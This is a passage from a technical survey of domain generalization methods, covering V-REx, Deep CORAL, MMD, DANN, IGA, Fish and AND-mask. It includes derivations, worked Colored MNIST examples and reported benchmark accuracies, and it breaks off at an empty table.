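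Xie and colleagues tested RVP on PACS with $\lambda = 1.13$ and ten repetitions. It beat ERM on all four held-out domains by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, while the standard deviation between repetitions was 0.6 to 2.4 points. On VLCS it did not consistently improve on ERM. For each run they reported the best test accuracy over 5,000 iterations, which inflates the results of every method. Strong penalties lowered accuracy on PACS. With sketches held out, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 cut V-REx's accuracy from 82.2% to 77.7% and RVP's from 81.8% to 77.0%.

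On Colored MNIST, RVP, V-REx and IRM all learned shape, with either two or five training domains. A further experiment removed the average risk from the objective and only pushed the risk of every training domain towards a common target, first 0.5 and later 5,000. These models followed colour, and later the opposite of colour, and ignored shape. Their best accuracy was almost the same with half the labels flipped, which leaves shape with no information about the label. The test is harsh because a network that uses only shape cannot get its cross-entropy loss below 0.56, so it cannot reach the initial target. It still confirms that a bad rule can produce equal risk across domains, and that V-REx depends on the average-risk term to pick a good one.

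## Matching feature means and covariances: Deep CORAL and its relatives

V-REx reduces each domain to one number, its risk. Deep CORAL (correlation alignment) instead compares the network's features across domains, without using the labels. The hope is that if photographs and sketches of dogs produce features with the same statistics, a classifier head that works on the photographs will also work on the sketches.

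### The loss and its gradient

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, defined the loss for two domains, a source $S$ and a target $T$. Each training step has three parts:

1. Pass a batch of $n_S$ source examples and $n_T$ target examples through the same network and record the outputs of one layer with $d$ units. The result is a matrix $D_S$ with one row per source example and one column per feature, and a matrix $D_T$ for the target.
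2. Subtract the mean of each column, which gives the centred matrices $\tilde D_S$ and $\tilde D_T$, and form the covariance matrices $C_S = \frac{1}{n_S-1}\tilde D_S^\top \tilde D_S$ and $C_T = \frac{1}{n_T-1}\tilde D_T^\top \tilde D_T$. The diagonal of each matrix holds the variances of the features, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of features.
3. Subtract one covariance matrix from the other, square every entry and add up the squares. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of the difference.

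The loss is the sum divided by $4d^2$:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2.$$

Dividing by $d^2$, the number of entries, keeps the loss from growing just because the layer is wide. The 4 disappears in the gradient, where it cancels one factor of 2 from the square and another from the covariance:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CORAL}}}{\partial D_S} = \frac{1}{d^2(n_S-1)}\,\tilde D_S\,(C_S - C_T), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CORAL}}}{\partial D_T} = -\frac{1}{d^2(n_T-1)}\,\tilde D_T\,(C_S - C_T).$$

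Suppose two features are more strongly correlated in the source than in the target. Gradient descent then moves both features towards their means on source examples where they deviate in the same direction, and away from their means where they deviate in opposite directions. It does the reverse on target examples, which brings the two correlations closer together.

A network can reduce the loss to zero by mapping every input to the same point, since both domains then have zero covariance, but no classifier can use those features. Sun and Saenko therefore add the loss to the ordinary classification loss with a weight $\lambda$. Their formula allows a separate term for each of several layers.

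The classification loss keeps the features from collapsing completely, but not from shrinking. Covariances grow with the square of the feature scale, so the CORAL loss grows with the fourth power, and halving every feature cuts the loss to one sixteenth. If the matched layer feeds a classifier head, doubling the head's weights offsets the change and keeps every prediction the same. The penalty then falls even though the domains are no more alike.

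Sun and Saenko chose $\lambda$ so that the classification and CORAL losses were about equal at the end of training. Their last layer started with very small random weights, so the CORAL loss began near zero and took a few hundred iterations to reach the size of the classification loss. The CORAL loss did not fall steadily after that, but in a comparison run with $\lambda = 0$ the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times what it was with the penalty. The penalty therefore mainly kept the covariances from moving far apart while the network adapted to the source data.

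### Origins in domain adaptation

CORAL began as a fixed linear transformation for domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled inputs from the target domain. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) illustrates the aim with a target domain of Western films. Most people in these films wear hats, so head and hat features occur together more often than in other pictures, and the method transfers that correlation to the source data.

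CORAL first normalizes every feature to mean 0 and variance 1 in each domain. It then multiplies the source features by $C_S^{-1/2}$, which removes their correlations ("whitening"), and by $C_T^{1/2}$, which gives them the target's correlations ("re-colouring"). An ordinary classifier then trains on the adjusted source features and their labels. Sun and colleagues add the identity matrix to both covariance matrices to keep the inverse stable. They advise against whitening both domains, because the two sets of features probably occupy different subspaces.

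Deep CORAL makes the same comparison during network training, so the network learns a nonlinear transformation. The method is also symmetric because both domains pass through one shared network, whereas linear CORAL alters only the source features.

Sun and Saenko tested Deep CORAL on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of office object with pictures from Amazon's website, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, once for each of the six ordered pairs of source and target, and applied the loss to its final layer, which has one output per category. Deep CORAL averaged 72.1% accuracy on the target domains, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation and 70.4% for linear CORAL. The gain over the unadapted network was 4.8 points from Amazon to webcam but at most 0.3 points between the SLR camera and the webcam, where accuracy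 already exceeded 95%.

*Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Domain Adaptation Techniques for Image Recognition* (Muthireddy and Preciado-Grijalva, 2021) later reran Deep CORAL on the six transfers and found that it raised accuracy on three and lowered it on the other three. The largest drop was from 94.2% to 74.4%, from webcam to SLR camera. Average accuracy over all six was 55.0% with Deep CORAL and 58.1% without adaptation. The unadapted network was also far less accurate than Sun and Saenko's, at 43.1% against 61.6% from Amazon to webcam, so the training setup may explain as much of the drop as the CORAL loss does.

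### Reuse between training domains

Domain generalization provides no target inputs, so the penalty has to compare the training domains with one another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* defines CORAL as matching the mean and covariance of the feature distributions. This version differs from the 2016 loss in three ways.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split each network into a featurizer and a classifier head, and match the featurizer's output. For photographs, the featurizer is a ResNet-50 without its last layer. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, likewise applies CORAL to the activations of the last layer before the classifier. The 2016 Deep CORAL experiments matched the class scores instead.

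The penalty also includes the means, and it averages over all pairs of training domains. The penalty function in *experiments.algorithms.deepCORAL*, a Python module for graph data, is an adaptation of DomainBed's and shows the arithmetic. For $m$ training domains with feature means $\mu_i$ and covariances $C_i$, it computes

$$D(\theta) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big[\frac1d\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 + \frac{1}{d^2}\,\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2\Big].$$

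The factor 1/4 is missing, so a given $\lambda$ penalizes covariance differences four times as strongly here as in the 2016 formula.

The mean term matters for shifts in style. Suppose a network has a feature that equals 1 for every photograph and −1 for every sketch. The feature is constant within each domain, so its variance and its covariance with any other feature are zero in both. It therefore adds nothing to the 2016 loss, although it identifies the domain perfectly. Its mean term is $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$, which training will reduce. Linear CORAL avoided this problem because it normalized the means beforehand.

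Moving from adaptation to generalization also weakens the theoretical case for matching. Zhang (2021), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*, gives the bound that motivates most adaptation methods. For any classifier $h$ from a chosen class,

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + d(S,T) + \beta,$$

where $d(S,T)$ is a distance between the source and target distributions and $\beta$ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can reach on the two domains. In adaptation, a penalty can reduce $d(S,T)$ directly because the target inputs are available. In generalization the target is unknown, and making the training domains alike brings them closer to it only under a further assumption. One that would suffice is that the test domain is a mixture of the training domains, but in that case there would be little new about it.

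### Which statistics the relatives compare

Deep Domain Confusion, an earlier adaptation method, compares only the means. It adds a narrow extra layer to the network and penalizes the squared distance between that layer's average output on the source and on the target. Two domains with the same average features but very different spread therefore receive no penalty. Sun and Saenko consider their 2016 loss more powerful for this reason, but it leaves out the means, so it misses domains whose features differ only in their average.

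Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the comparison of means to other statistics. It first applies a fixed map $\psi$ to the features $z$, usually into a much larger space, and then compares the averages there:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \big\|\mathbb{E}_S\,\psi(z) - \mathbb{E}_T\,\psi(z)\big\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_S,z_S') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_T,z_T') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_S,z_T).$$

The kernel $k(z,z')$ is the inner product of $\psi(z)$ and $\psi(z')$, so a program can compute the distance from pairs of examples without ever forming $\psi$. The choice of kernel determines what MMD measures. With the plain inner product $k(z,z') = z^\top z'$, it is the squared difference of means used in Deep Domain Confusion. With the polynomial kernel $(1+z^\top z')^2 = 1 + 2z^\top z' + (z^\top z')^2$, it becomes

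$$\text{MMD}^2 = 2\,\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2 + \big\|\mathbb{E}_S[zz^\top] - \mathbb{E}_T[zz^\top]\big\|_F^2.$$

When both means are zero, the matrices $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ are the covariances, and the expression equals the CORAL loss apart from the constant. Sun and colleagues point out this similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical, so it depends on every moment. The Deep Adaptation Network (DAN) combines several kernels and, in its full form, applies them at several layers. It averaged 71.3% in the Office comparison.

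Adversarial matching replaces the fixed distance with a learned one. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second network, the discriminator, learns to predict an example's domain from its features. The featurizer simultaneously learns to make that prediction fail while keeping the features useful for the classifier. If the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance, the feature distributions are identical. A trained discriminator may fail even when they differ, and training two networks against each other is harder than minimizing a fixed formula such as CORAL's.

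Adversarial training can also pull the features closer together, a milder form of the collapse that Sun and Saenko described. Zhu (2022) plots this collapse for DANN and its class-conditional variant on PACS, VLCS and iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The collapse was smaller on iWildCam, which Zhu attributes to its 323 domains. With so many domains, the discriminator is hard to train and has little influence on the features.

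The class-conditional variant, C-DANN, matches the distribution of the features separately within each class. Among the methods in this table, it alone uses labels in the penalty:

| Method | What it compares between domains |
|---|---|
| Deep Domain Confusion | Means |
| Deep CORAL, 2016 loss | Covariances |
| CORAL in DomainBed | Means and covariances |
| MMD, polynomial kernel of degree 2 | Means and uncentred second moments |
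| MMD, Gaussian kernel | All moments |
| DANN | The whole distribution, up to the discriminator's ability |
| C-DANN | The distribution within each class, up to the discriminator's ability |

Matching within classes is difficult in domain adaptation because the target domain has no labels, and Zhang describes methods that use the model's predictions in their place. In domain generalization, every training domain has labels, so this problem doesn't arise among them.

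### Colour and shape as two features

Colored MNIST shows what a penalty without labels can and cannot detect. Let the shape $s$ be $1$ for digits 5 to 9 and $-1$ for digits 0 to 4, the colour $c$ be $1$ for red and $-1$ for green, and the label be $y = \pm 1$. If the two labels are equally common, $s$ and $c$ both have mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain.

Half the images are red in each of the training domains, A and B, so if a network's only feature is colour, that feature has the same distribution in both. The CORAL penalty is therefore zero, with or without the mean term. A Gaussian-kernel MMD is also zero, and a discriminator can do no better than guess the domain.

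A network that keeps both features has a small penalty. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases, so the average of $sy$ is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in A and 80% in B, so the average of $cy$ is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. Given the label, shape and colour are independent, and the covariance of $s$ and $c$ is the product of the two averages:

$$C_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

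The matrices differ by 0.1 in two entries, so the squared Frobenius distance is $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$. With $d = 2$, the CORAL loss is $0.02/16 = 0.00125$. The best discriminator using both features guesses A when shape and colour agree and B when they disagree, and is right only 52.5% of the time.

This penalty depends on the combination of the two features, and removing either one brings it to zero. The classification loss decides which one goes. With the best predictor on each representation, the average cross-entropy over the training domains is:

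| Representation | CORAL loss | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0 | 0.423 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0.562 |
| Both | 0.00125 | 0.354 |

If the features keep their scale of ±1, the objective is lowest with both features up to a penalty weight of about 55, and with colour alone above that. Shape alone is never optimal because it has the same penalty as colour alone and a higher training loss. A strong CORAL penalty would therefore remove shape, the only feature that still works in the held-out domain.

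Training dynamics support the same conclusion. If the network multiplies shape by $a$ and colour by $b$, the loss is $0.00125\,a^2b^2$. Under small gradient steps on this loss alone, $a^2$ and $b^2$ fall at the same rate, so the feature with the smaller scale vanishes first. That feature is probably shape, because ERM favours colour here.

Matching other moments would not help, because in each of A and B, swapping $s$ and $c$ leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Any penalty that uses only these features, without labels, must therefore treat them symmetrically. Labels break the symmetry, because among images with label 1, the average of $c$ is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, while the average of $s$ is 0.5 in both. A class-conditional penalty is therefore positive for colour and zero for shape, as the task requires.

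Access to inputs from the held-out domain does not solve the problem either. The covariance of $s$ and $c$ there is −0.4, and linear CORAL, with domain A as its source, would adjust the source features to match it exactly. A least-squares classifier trained on the adjusted features then puts a weight of about 0.55 on shape and 0.87 on colour, so it still predicts by colour whenever the two disagree, and it is wrong on 90% of the held-out images. The bound from domain adaptation holds but is useless here, because on colour alone the distance $d(S,T)$ between A and the held-out domain is zero, but every classifier's error rates on the two domains sum to 1, so $\beta = 1$. Zhang's survey states that $\beta$ is expected to be negligible, but also notes that aligning the inputs often fails to align the relation between features and labels.

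CORAL's results are consistent with this arithmetic. On DomainBed's slightly different version of Colored MNIST, it averaged 57.6% accuracy even with test-domain validation, compared with 58.5% for ERM.

### Unequal class shares

The calculation above assumed equal class shares in every domain. If the shares differ, feature matching penalizes good features directly. Suppose label 1 makes up 50% of the examples in one training domain and 90% in another. A feature that equals the label, $z = y$, predicts perfectly, but it has mean 0 and variance 1 in the first domain and mean 0.8 and variance 0.36 in the second. The 2016 loss is then $0.64^2/4 \approx 0.10$, about 80 times the loss for shape and colour together, and DomainBed's version, which adds a mean term, is about 1.05. A feature unrelated to the label has the same distribution in both domains and so no penalty. The penalty therefore pushes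 the network to discard information about the class. The errors in the example of Arjovsky and colleagues come from the same mismatch.

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, examined two of the *WILDS* datasets and found a strong correlation between certain domains and certain labels, mainly in iWildCam. Each domain there is one camera, and a camera near a waterhole photographs a different mix of species from one in dense forest. Matching the features of two such cameras penalizes differences caused by the animals as if the scenery had caused them. C-DANN avoids this error for species that both cameras photograph, because it matches features class by class, but it has nothing to match for a species that only one camera has photographed.

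## Aligning average gradients: IGA, Fish and gradient masking

Feature matching fails on Colored MNIST because its penalty does not use the labels. Gradients depend on them. The domain gradient is the gradient of one domain's risk with respect to the model's weights:

$$g_e(\theta) = \nabla_\theta R_e(\theta).$$

A gradient step on domain A alone, with a small learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_A$ and changes the risk in domain B by about $-\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B$. If this inner product is positive, the step lowers the risk in both domains, and the model is probably learning something they share. If it is negative, the step lowers the risk in A but raises it in B.

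Three methods build on this idea:

- Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), which Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) proposed in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, minimizes the spread of the domain gradients.
- Fish, which Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, increases the inner product between domain gradients.
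- AND-mask, from Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, adds nothing to the loss. It skips the update of any weight for which the domains disagree about the sign of the gradient.

A model with two weights shows what these quantities look like on Colored MNIST. Suppose the model gives label 1 the log-odds $as + bc$, where the shape $s$ and the colour $c$ are $\pm1$ as in the CORAL calculation. Each domain gradient then has two entries, one for $a$ and one for $b$:

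| Weights $(a, b)$ | $g_A$ | $g_B$ | Squared distance | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, (0, 0) | (−0.25, −0.40) | (−0.25, −0.30) | 0.0100 | 0.183 |
| Best shape rule, (1.10, 0) | (0, −0.300) | (0, −0.225) | 0.0056 | 0.068 |
| ERM solution, (1.10, 1.73) | (0.015, −0.043) | (−0.015, 0.043) | 0.0082 | −0.002 |

At the start of training, raising either the shape weight or the colour weight lowers the risk in both domains, so colour passes the test of mutual benefit just as shape does, although the size of its benefit differs between A and B. By the end of ERM training, the two domain gradients are exactly opposed. The gradients are closer together and have a larger inner product at the shape rule than at the ERM solution, so IGA and Fish both favour the shape rule if their penalty weights are high enough.

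### Distance against inner product

For two domains, the Fish objective is

$$\tfrac12\,(R_A + R_B) - \gamma\, g_A\cdot g_B,$$

and with more domains the inner product becomes an average over all pairs. IGA instead adds the variance of the domain gradients, summed over the weights, which for two domains is $\|g_A-g_B\|^2/4$. An identity connects the two quantities:

$$\|g_A-g_B\|^2 = \|g_A\|^2 + \|g_B\|^2 - 2\,g_A\cdot g_B.$$

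Reducing the distance between two domains' gradients increases their inner product and also shrinks both gradients. Maximizing the inner product alone amounts to reducing the distance while also rewarding long gradients.

This difference matters most where every domain gradient is zero, which happens when one set of weights is optimal in all training domains. IGA's penalty is at its minimum of zero there, so the ERM solution also minimizes the IGA objective at any penalty weight. Shi and colleagues criticize IGA for this, because such a solution can still fail in a new domain. The Fish objective can be lower at a different point, where the risk is higher but the gradients are large and aligned.

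Fish's advantage is limited, however, because if all domain gradients are exactly zero, the gradient of their inner product is zero too, and training stays at that point. Whether training returns to the point from nearby depends on $\gamma$. For a single weight with the same curvature $h$ in both domains, moving a distance $\delta$ from the shared minimum raises the average risk by $\frac12 h\delta^2$ and the inner product by $h^2\delta^2$, so the objective changes by $(\frac12 h - \gamma h^2)\,\delta^2$. The point remains a minimum as long as $\gamma < 1/(2h)$.

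Rewarding long gradients also has a drawback, because a model that is confidently wrong has long gradients that agree across domains. In the two-weight model, the inner product approaches 0.81, more than four times its starting value, as both weights go to minus infinity together. When Shi and colleagues optimized the objective directly, they divided out the gradients' lengths to keep the gradients from exploding, which leaves only the cosine of the angle between them.

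### IGA: a penalty and a step

Koyama and Yamaguchi start from the condition that defines an invariant predictor. They represent the predictor for domain $e$ by the network after one gradient step on that domain, with weights $\theta - \alpha g_e$. The shared predictor is the network after one step on the average gradient $\bar g$. The two predictors are close when the domain gradients are close, which gives the objective

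$$\frac1m\sum_e R_e\big(\theta-\alpha\,\bar g(\theta)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_e \|g_e(\theta)-\bar g(\theta)\|^2.$$

The penalty applies to $\theta$, but the risk and the final predictor use the weights one gradient step later. A linear example in the paper shows why the step is necessary. The cause $X_1$ is standard normal, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus standard normal noise, and $X_2$ is $eY$ plus standard normal noise, where $e$ differs between domains. The predictor is $\theta_1X_1+\theta_2X_2$, and the loss is squared error. The causal rule $(1, 0)$ has the domain gradient $(0, -2e)$, which differs between domains because putting weight on $X_2$ would reduce the error by different amounts. Only the weights $(2, 0)$ have equal domain gradients, and their gradient is $(2, 0)$ in every domain.

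The predictor $2X_1$ is no better than always predicting 0, since both have a risk of 2. One step with $\alpha = 1/2$ turns $(2,0)$ into $(1,0)$, the causal rule. An implementation that used a large penalty weight but left out the step would return $2X_1$.

Koyama and Yamaguchi also show that the IGA objective approximately bounds the worst risk over combinations of training domains whose weights may be negative, the same kind of set that MM-REx uses. Allowing more negative weights increases the penalty weight in the bound.

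On Colored MNIST, IGA reached 62.0% accuracy in the worst domain, counting both training and test domains, against 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. An extended version of the dataset adds a blue channel that is on more often in some domains than in others. The label flips with probability 0.25 when blue is off and 0.75 when it is on, so the relation between shape and label reverses when blue is on. A rule that uses only shape has a worst-case accuracy of 25%, while one that combines shape with blue can reach 75%. IGA reached 59.4%, against 43.0% for IRM and 17.6% for ERM, so it must have used blue. Exact matching of feature distributions would have ruled out using blue, because its frequency varies by domain.

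These results required using every training example in each step. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches, which they say kept them from applying the method to larger image datasets. With a small batch, sampling noise increases the distance between domain gradients even if the true gradients are equal, so the penalty acts mostly on noise.

### IGA on the whole network and on the classifier head

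Ramé and colleagues ran IGA on DomainBed's Colored MNIST and on OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The table gives average accuracy over the held-out domains, in percent, with test-domain validation:

| Method | Colored MNIST | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| IGA, gradients of all weights | 58.0 | 56.9 |
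| IGA, gradients of the classifier head only | 58.3 | 67.2 |
| The same, with a warm-up phase of plain ERM | 59.2 | 67.0 |
| The same, with warm-up and a moving average of the gradients | 65.2 | 67.2 |

On OfficeHome, applying IGA to all weights lowered accuracy in every held-out style. The largest drop was on product pictures, from 74.1% to 59.5%, with wide variation between runs. Restricting the penalty to the classifier head instead gave a gain of 0.8 points over ERM. However, the all-weights result (56.9%) comes from DomainBed's implementation of IGA and the head-only results come from the Fishr codebase, so the choice of weights is not the only difference between them.

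Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain to the early layers of the network, which need to adapt to differences in raw pixels between, say, art and photographs. The linear example suggests another reason. The causal rule's gradients differed across domains only in the component for the weight on $X_2$, which the rule sets to zero. If a featurizer passes on only $X_1$, the head's gradient at the causal rule is zero in every domain, so the penalty is zero too. Penalizing only the head thus brings IGA close to IRM's condition that one head be optimal in every domain.

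On Colored MNIST, most of the improvement came from the moving average, which pools each domain's gradient over recent batches. With the reversed domain held out, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 50.0%. The gain from pooling fits Koyama and Yamaguchi's experience with small batches. Under training-domain validation, no variant exceeded 10.1% on that domain.

### The Fish algorithm

The gradient of an inner product of gradients involves second derivatives, which are expensive in a large network. Fish approximates it with ordinary gradient steps. One iteration runs as follows:

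1. Copy the current weights $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$.
2. Put the training domains in random order.
3. For each domain in turn, draw a batch, compute the gradient of its loss at the current $\tilde\theta$, and update the copy by $\tilde\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \alpha\,\tilde g$.
4. After the last domain, move the original weights part of the way towards the copy: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$.

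Each inner step starts where the previous domain's step ended, and this produces the alignment. Take two domains and let A come first. The second gradient is then $g_B$ evaluated at $\theta-\alpha g_A$. With $H_B$ for the Hessian of $R_B$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$g_B(\theta-\alpha g_A) = g_B - \alpha H_B\, g_A + O(\alpha^2),$$

with all terms on the right evaluated at $\theta$. Adding the two steps gives the total movement of the copy:

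$$\tilde\theta-\theta = -\alpha\,(g_A+g_B) + \alpha^2 H_B\, g_A + O(\alpha^3).$$

If B comes first, the second-order term is $\alpha^2 H_A\, g_B$. The random order makes both equally likely, so the expected movement contains their average. By the product rule, $\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B) = H_A\, g_B + H_B\, g_A$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\theta-\theta] = -\alpha\,(g_A+g_B) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B) + O(\alpha^3).$$

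The first term is an ERM step, and the second moves the weights in the direction that increases the inner product. Theorem 3.1 of Shi and colleagues states the result for any number of domains. If the ERM part is subtracted from Fish's expected update, the cosine between the remainder and the update that would increase the average inner product tends to 1 as $\alpha\to0$. The theorem concerns only the remainder's direction. Their proof adapts an analysis of Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm that takes its inner steps on batches from a single task.

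With this approximation, the penalty weight can't be set directly. Dividing the two-domain formula by $2\alpha$ shows that Fish behaves like the original objective with $\gamma = \alpha/4$. With $m$ domains, each pair contributes a term of the same form, and the implied weight is $\alpha(m-1)/4$. A stronger penalty requires larger inner steps, which also make the approximation less accurate.

In the two-weight model of Colored MNIST, the extra term pushes the weights in the right direction at the ERM solution, raising the weight on shape and lowering the weight on colour. But with $\alpha = 0.1$ it shifts the point where training settles by only about 0.0001. The term can have a larger effect in a large network, because it grows with the curvature, which is very high in some directions in weight space.

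Shi and colleagues also derived SmoothFish, which restores an explicit penalty weight, $\gamma$. It computes the ERM update from the same starting parameters as Fish's update, then adds $\gamma$ times the difference (Fish's update minus the ERM update) to the ERM update, so $\gamma = 0$ gives ERM and $\gamma = 1$ gives Fish. They tried values between 0 and 1 on six datasets from the WILDS benchmark and found that the choice made little difference. The Taylor argument assumes plain gradient steps, but on five of the six datasets they followed the benchmark in using Adam, which rescales each parameter's step separately, so the argument does not carry over unchanged.

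### Tests of Fish on constructed data

Shi and colleagues illustrate how ERM fails with a linear classifier on four binary features. In every domain, half the examples have all features off and belong to class 0. Another 40% belong to class 1 and have feature 1 on, along with feature 2 in the first training domain, feature 3 in the second, or feature 4 in the held-out domain. The remaining 10% have only feature 1 on, and 30% of them belong to class 1.

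A rule that uses only feature 1 is right on 93% of examples in every domain (50% + 40% + 3%). A rule that also uses features 2 and 3 can separate the 40% from the ambiguous 10% and is right on 97% in training. In the held-out domain, features 2 and 3 are always off, so this rule assigns everything to class 0 and is right on 57%.

| Method | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Weights on features 1 to 4 | Bias |
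|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Fish, and likewise direct optimization of the inner product | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.4 |

The example is hard for other penalties. The 97% rule is the best possible rule in both training domains, so as ERM converges, the gradient in each domain goes to zero and IGA's penalty vanishes. The IRM and V-REx penalties also vanish, because the same classifier is optimal in both domains and has equal risk in both.

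The printed weights make Fish's success look less robust. If the outputs are log-odds, Fish's model has an average training loss of about 0.57, compared with 0.12 for ERM's and 0.69 for an untrained model. It gets most labels right but with very little confidence, which keeps the gradients large. The held-out result is also fragile, because it depends only on the weight on feature 1 and the bias. To one decimal, these sum to 0.0 for Fish and 0.1 for ERM, so a small change in either model could switch its held-out accuracy between 57% and 93%.

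A larger test used CdSprites-N, a dataset of simple shapes that Shi and colleagues built for the purpose. The task is to tell squares from ovals. Each of the $N$ training domains has its own two colours, one for all its squares and one for all its ovals. A network can therefore fit the training data by memorizing which colour goes with which shape, although memorizing becomes harder as $N$ grows. In the test set, each shape gets one of the $2N$ training colours at random.

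They trained the same network with each method for $N$ from 5 to 50 and averaged five runs. Every method reached 100% training accuracy at every $N$. ERM's test accuracy stayed near chance with up to 20 domains and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish and direct optimization exceeded 90% with 10 or more domains and came near 100% with 20 or more. Fish was about ten times faster than direct optimization. It also raised the normalized inner product between domain gradients during training, which stayed flat under ERM.

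Fish takes several small steps before each update, and that alone could help generalization. Two comparisons separate this effect from the use of domains. In one, Reptile replaced Fish on CdSprites-N, so that all the inner steps of an iteration used the same domain. Its test accuracy was 50% at every $N$. In the other, Fish kept its inner loop, but every batch mixed examples from the domains at random:

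| Test accuracy (%) | CdSprites-N, $N=10$ | FMoW | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, batches by domain | 100.0 | 34.3 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| Fish, random batches | 50.0 | 33.4 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 66.5 |
| ERM | 50.0 | 31.7 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 |

The domain labels account for all of Fish's gain over ERM on CdSprites-N and for all of its 2.1-point gain on OfficeHome. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. On FMoW, a set of satellite images scored here by accuracy in the region where the model does worst, random batches gave 1.7 of the 2.6 points that Fish gained over ERM, and the remaining 0.9 is within the spread of the runs. On VLCS, ERM, Fish and Fish with random batches are practically equal, although the paper's text says that random grouping is worse on every dataset. Fish matched ERM on PACS, and its average over the seven DomainBed datasets was 67.1%, against 67.0%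 for ERM.

### Dropping the updates on which domains disagree

Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a pattern that helps in one domain enters the update even if it does nothing in the others. Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with the solutions marked in red arrows and the other with the solutions written in by hand. A learner trained on both books can score perfectly by following the arrows in one and the notes in the other, without learning any chess. If it learned this shortcut from only one book, it would fail on the other, because following arrows doesn't help with reading handwritten notes.

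Their alternative is a logical AND. For each weight $j$, the mask counts the signs of the domain gradients and lets the average gradient through only if enough of them agree:

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|\sum_e \operatorname{sign}\,[g_e]_j\big| \ge \tau\, m,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the number of domains. At $\tau = 1$ all domains must agree, and at $\tau = 0.5$ with four domains, three must. The theory behind the method calls for the geometric mean of the gradients, which is small whenever one factor is small. In practice optimizers such as Adam rescale the update anyway, so Parascandolo and colleagues keep the ordinary average and zero out the disputed entries. The extra computation is negligible.

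The mask suppresses patterns that the domains do not share. If the domain gradients are independent random vectors, the expected squared length of their average falls in proportion to $1/m$, while that of the masked average falls exponentially in $m$. In line with this, the mask kept a network from fitting CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when the labels were random and so there was no shared pattern to learn.

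Colour in Colored MNIST is a different case, because it is useful in both training domains. In the two-weight model, a network that uses only colour has a domain gradient of $\sigma(b) - 0.9$ in A and $\sigma(b) - 0.8$ in B, where $\sigma(b)$ is its predicted probability that colour is right. Both gradients are negative until $b$ reaches 1.39, the best value for domain B. Beyond that point their signs differ, so the mask freezes the weight. With shape included, the colour weight still ends up larger than the shape weight, which the mask holds to 1.10 or less, so the model follows colour whenever the two disagree. The mask limits a spurious feature to the strength justified by the training domain where it is least predictive, which only helps if the feature has little or no predictive value in some training domain.

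Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, identify further weaknesses in AND-mask. If the gradient signs at some weight were random, they would match across two domains half the time, across three a quarter of the time and across five only one time in sixteen. With $\tau = 1$ the mask therefore creates "dead zones" in which many weights receive no gradient. Training escapes them mainly through momentum, which keeps moving a weight in the direction of earlier updates. On a synthetic dataset of spirals, AND-mask's accuracy depended strongly on the momentum setting, and the method failed without momentum. Accuracy also fell as they added noise to the data, because a small disturbance can flip the sign of a tiny gradient, which the mask counts as much as a large one.

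SAND-mask replaces AND-mask's yes-or-no decision with a continuous scaling factor. This factor depends on whether the domain gradients agree in size as well as in sign, and it adjusts separately for each network weight during training. In the DomainBed results that Ramé and colleagues compiled, SAND-mask reached 62.3% on Colored MNIST with test-domain validation, against 58.6% for AND-mask and 57.8% for ERM. Both masks averaged below ERM over the whole benchmark.

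A vote on each weight also depends on how the problem assigns information to weights. Koyama and Yamaguchi tested several methods on linear problems with known invariant and spurious inputs. Each problem exists in a plain version and in a scrambled version, which mixes the inputs with a matrix so that no single input is purely invariant. These are the test errors with five training domains:

| Problem | ERM | IRM | AND-mask | IGA |
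|---|---|---|---|---|
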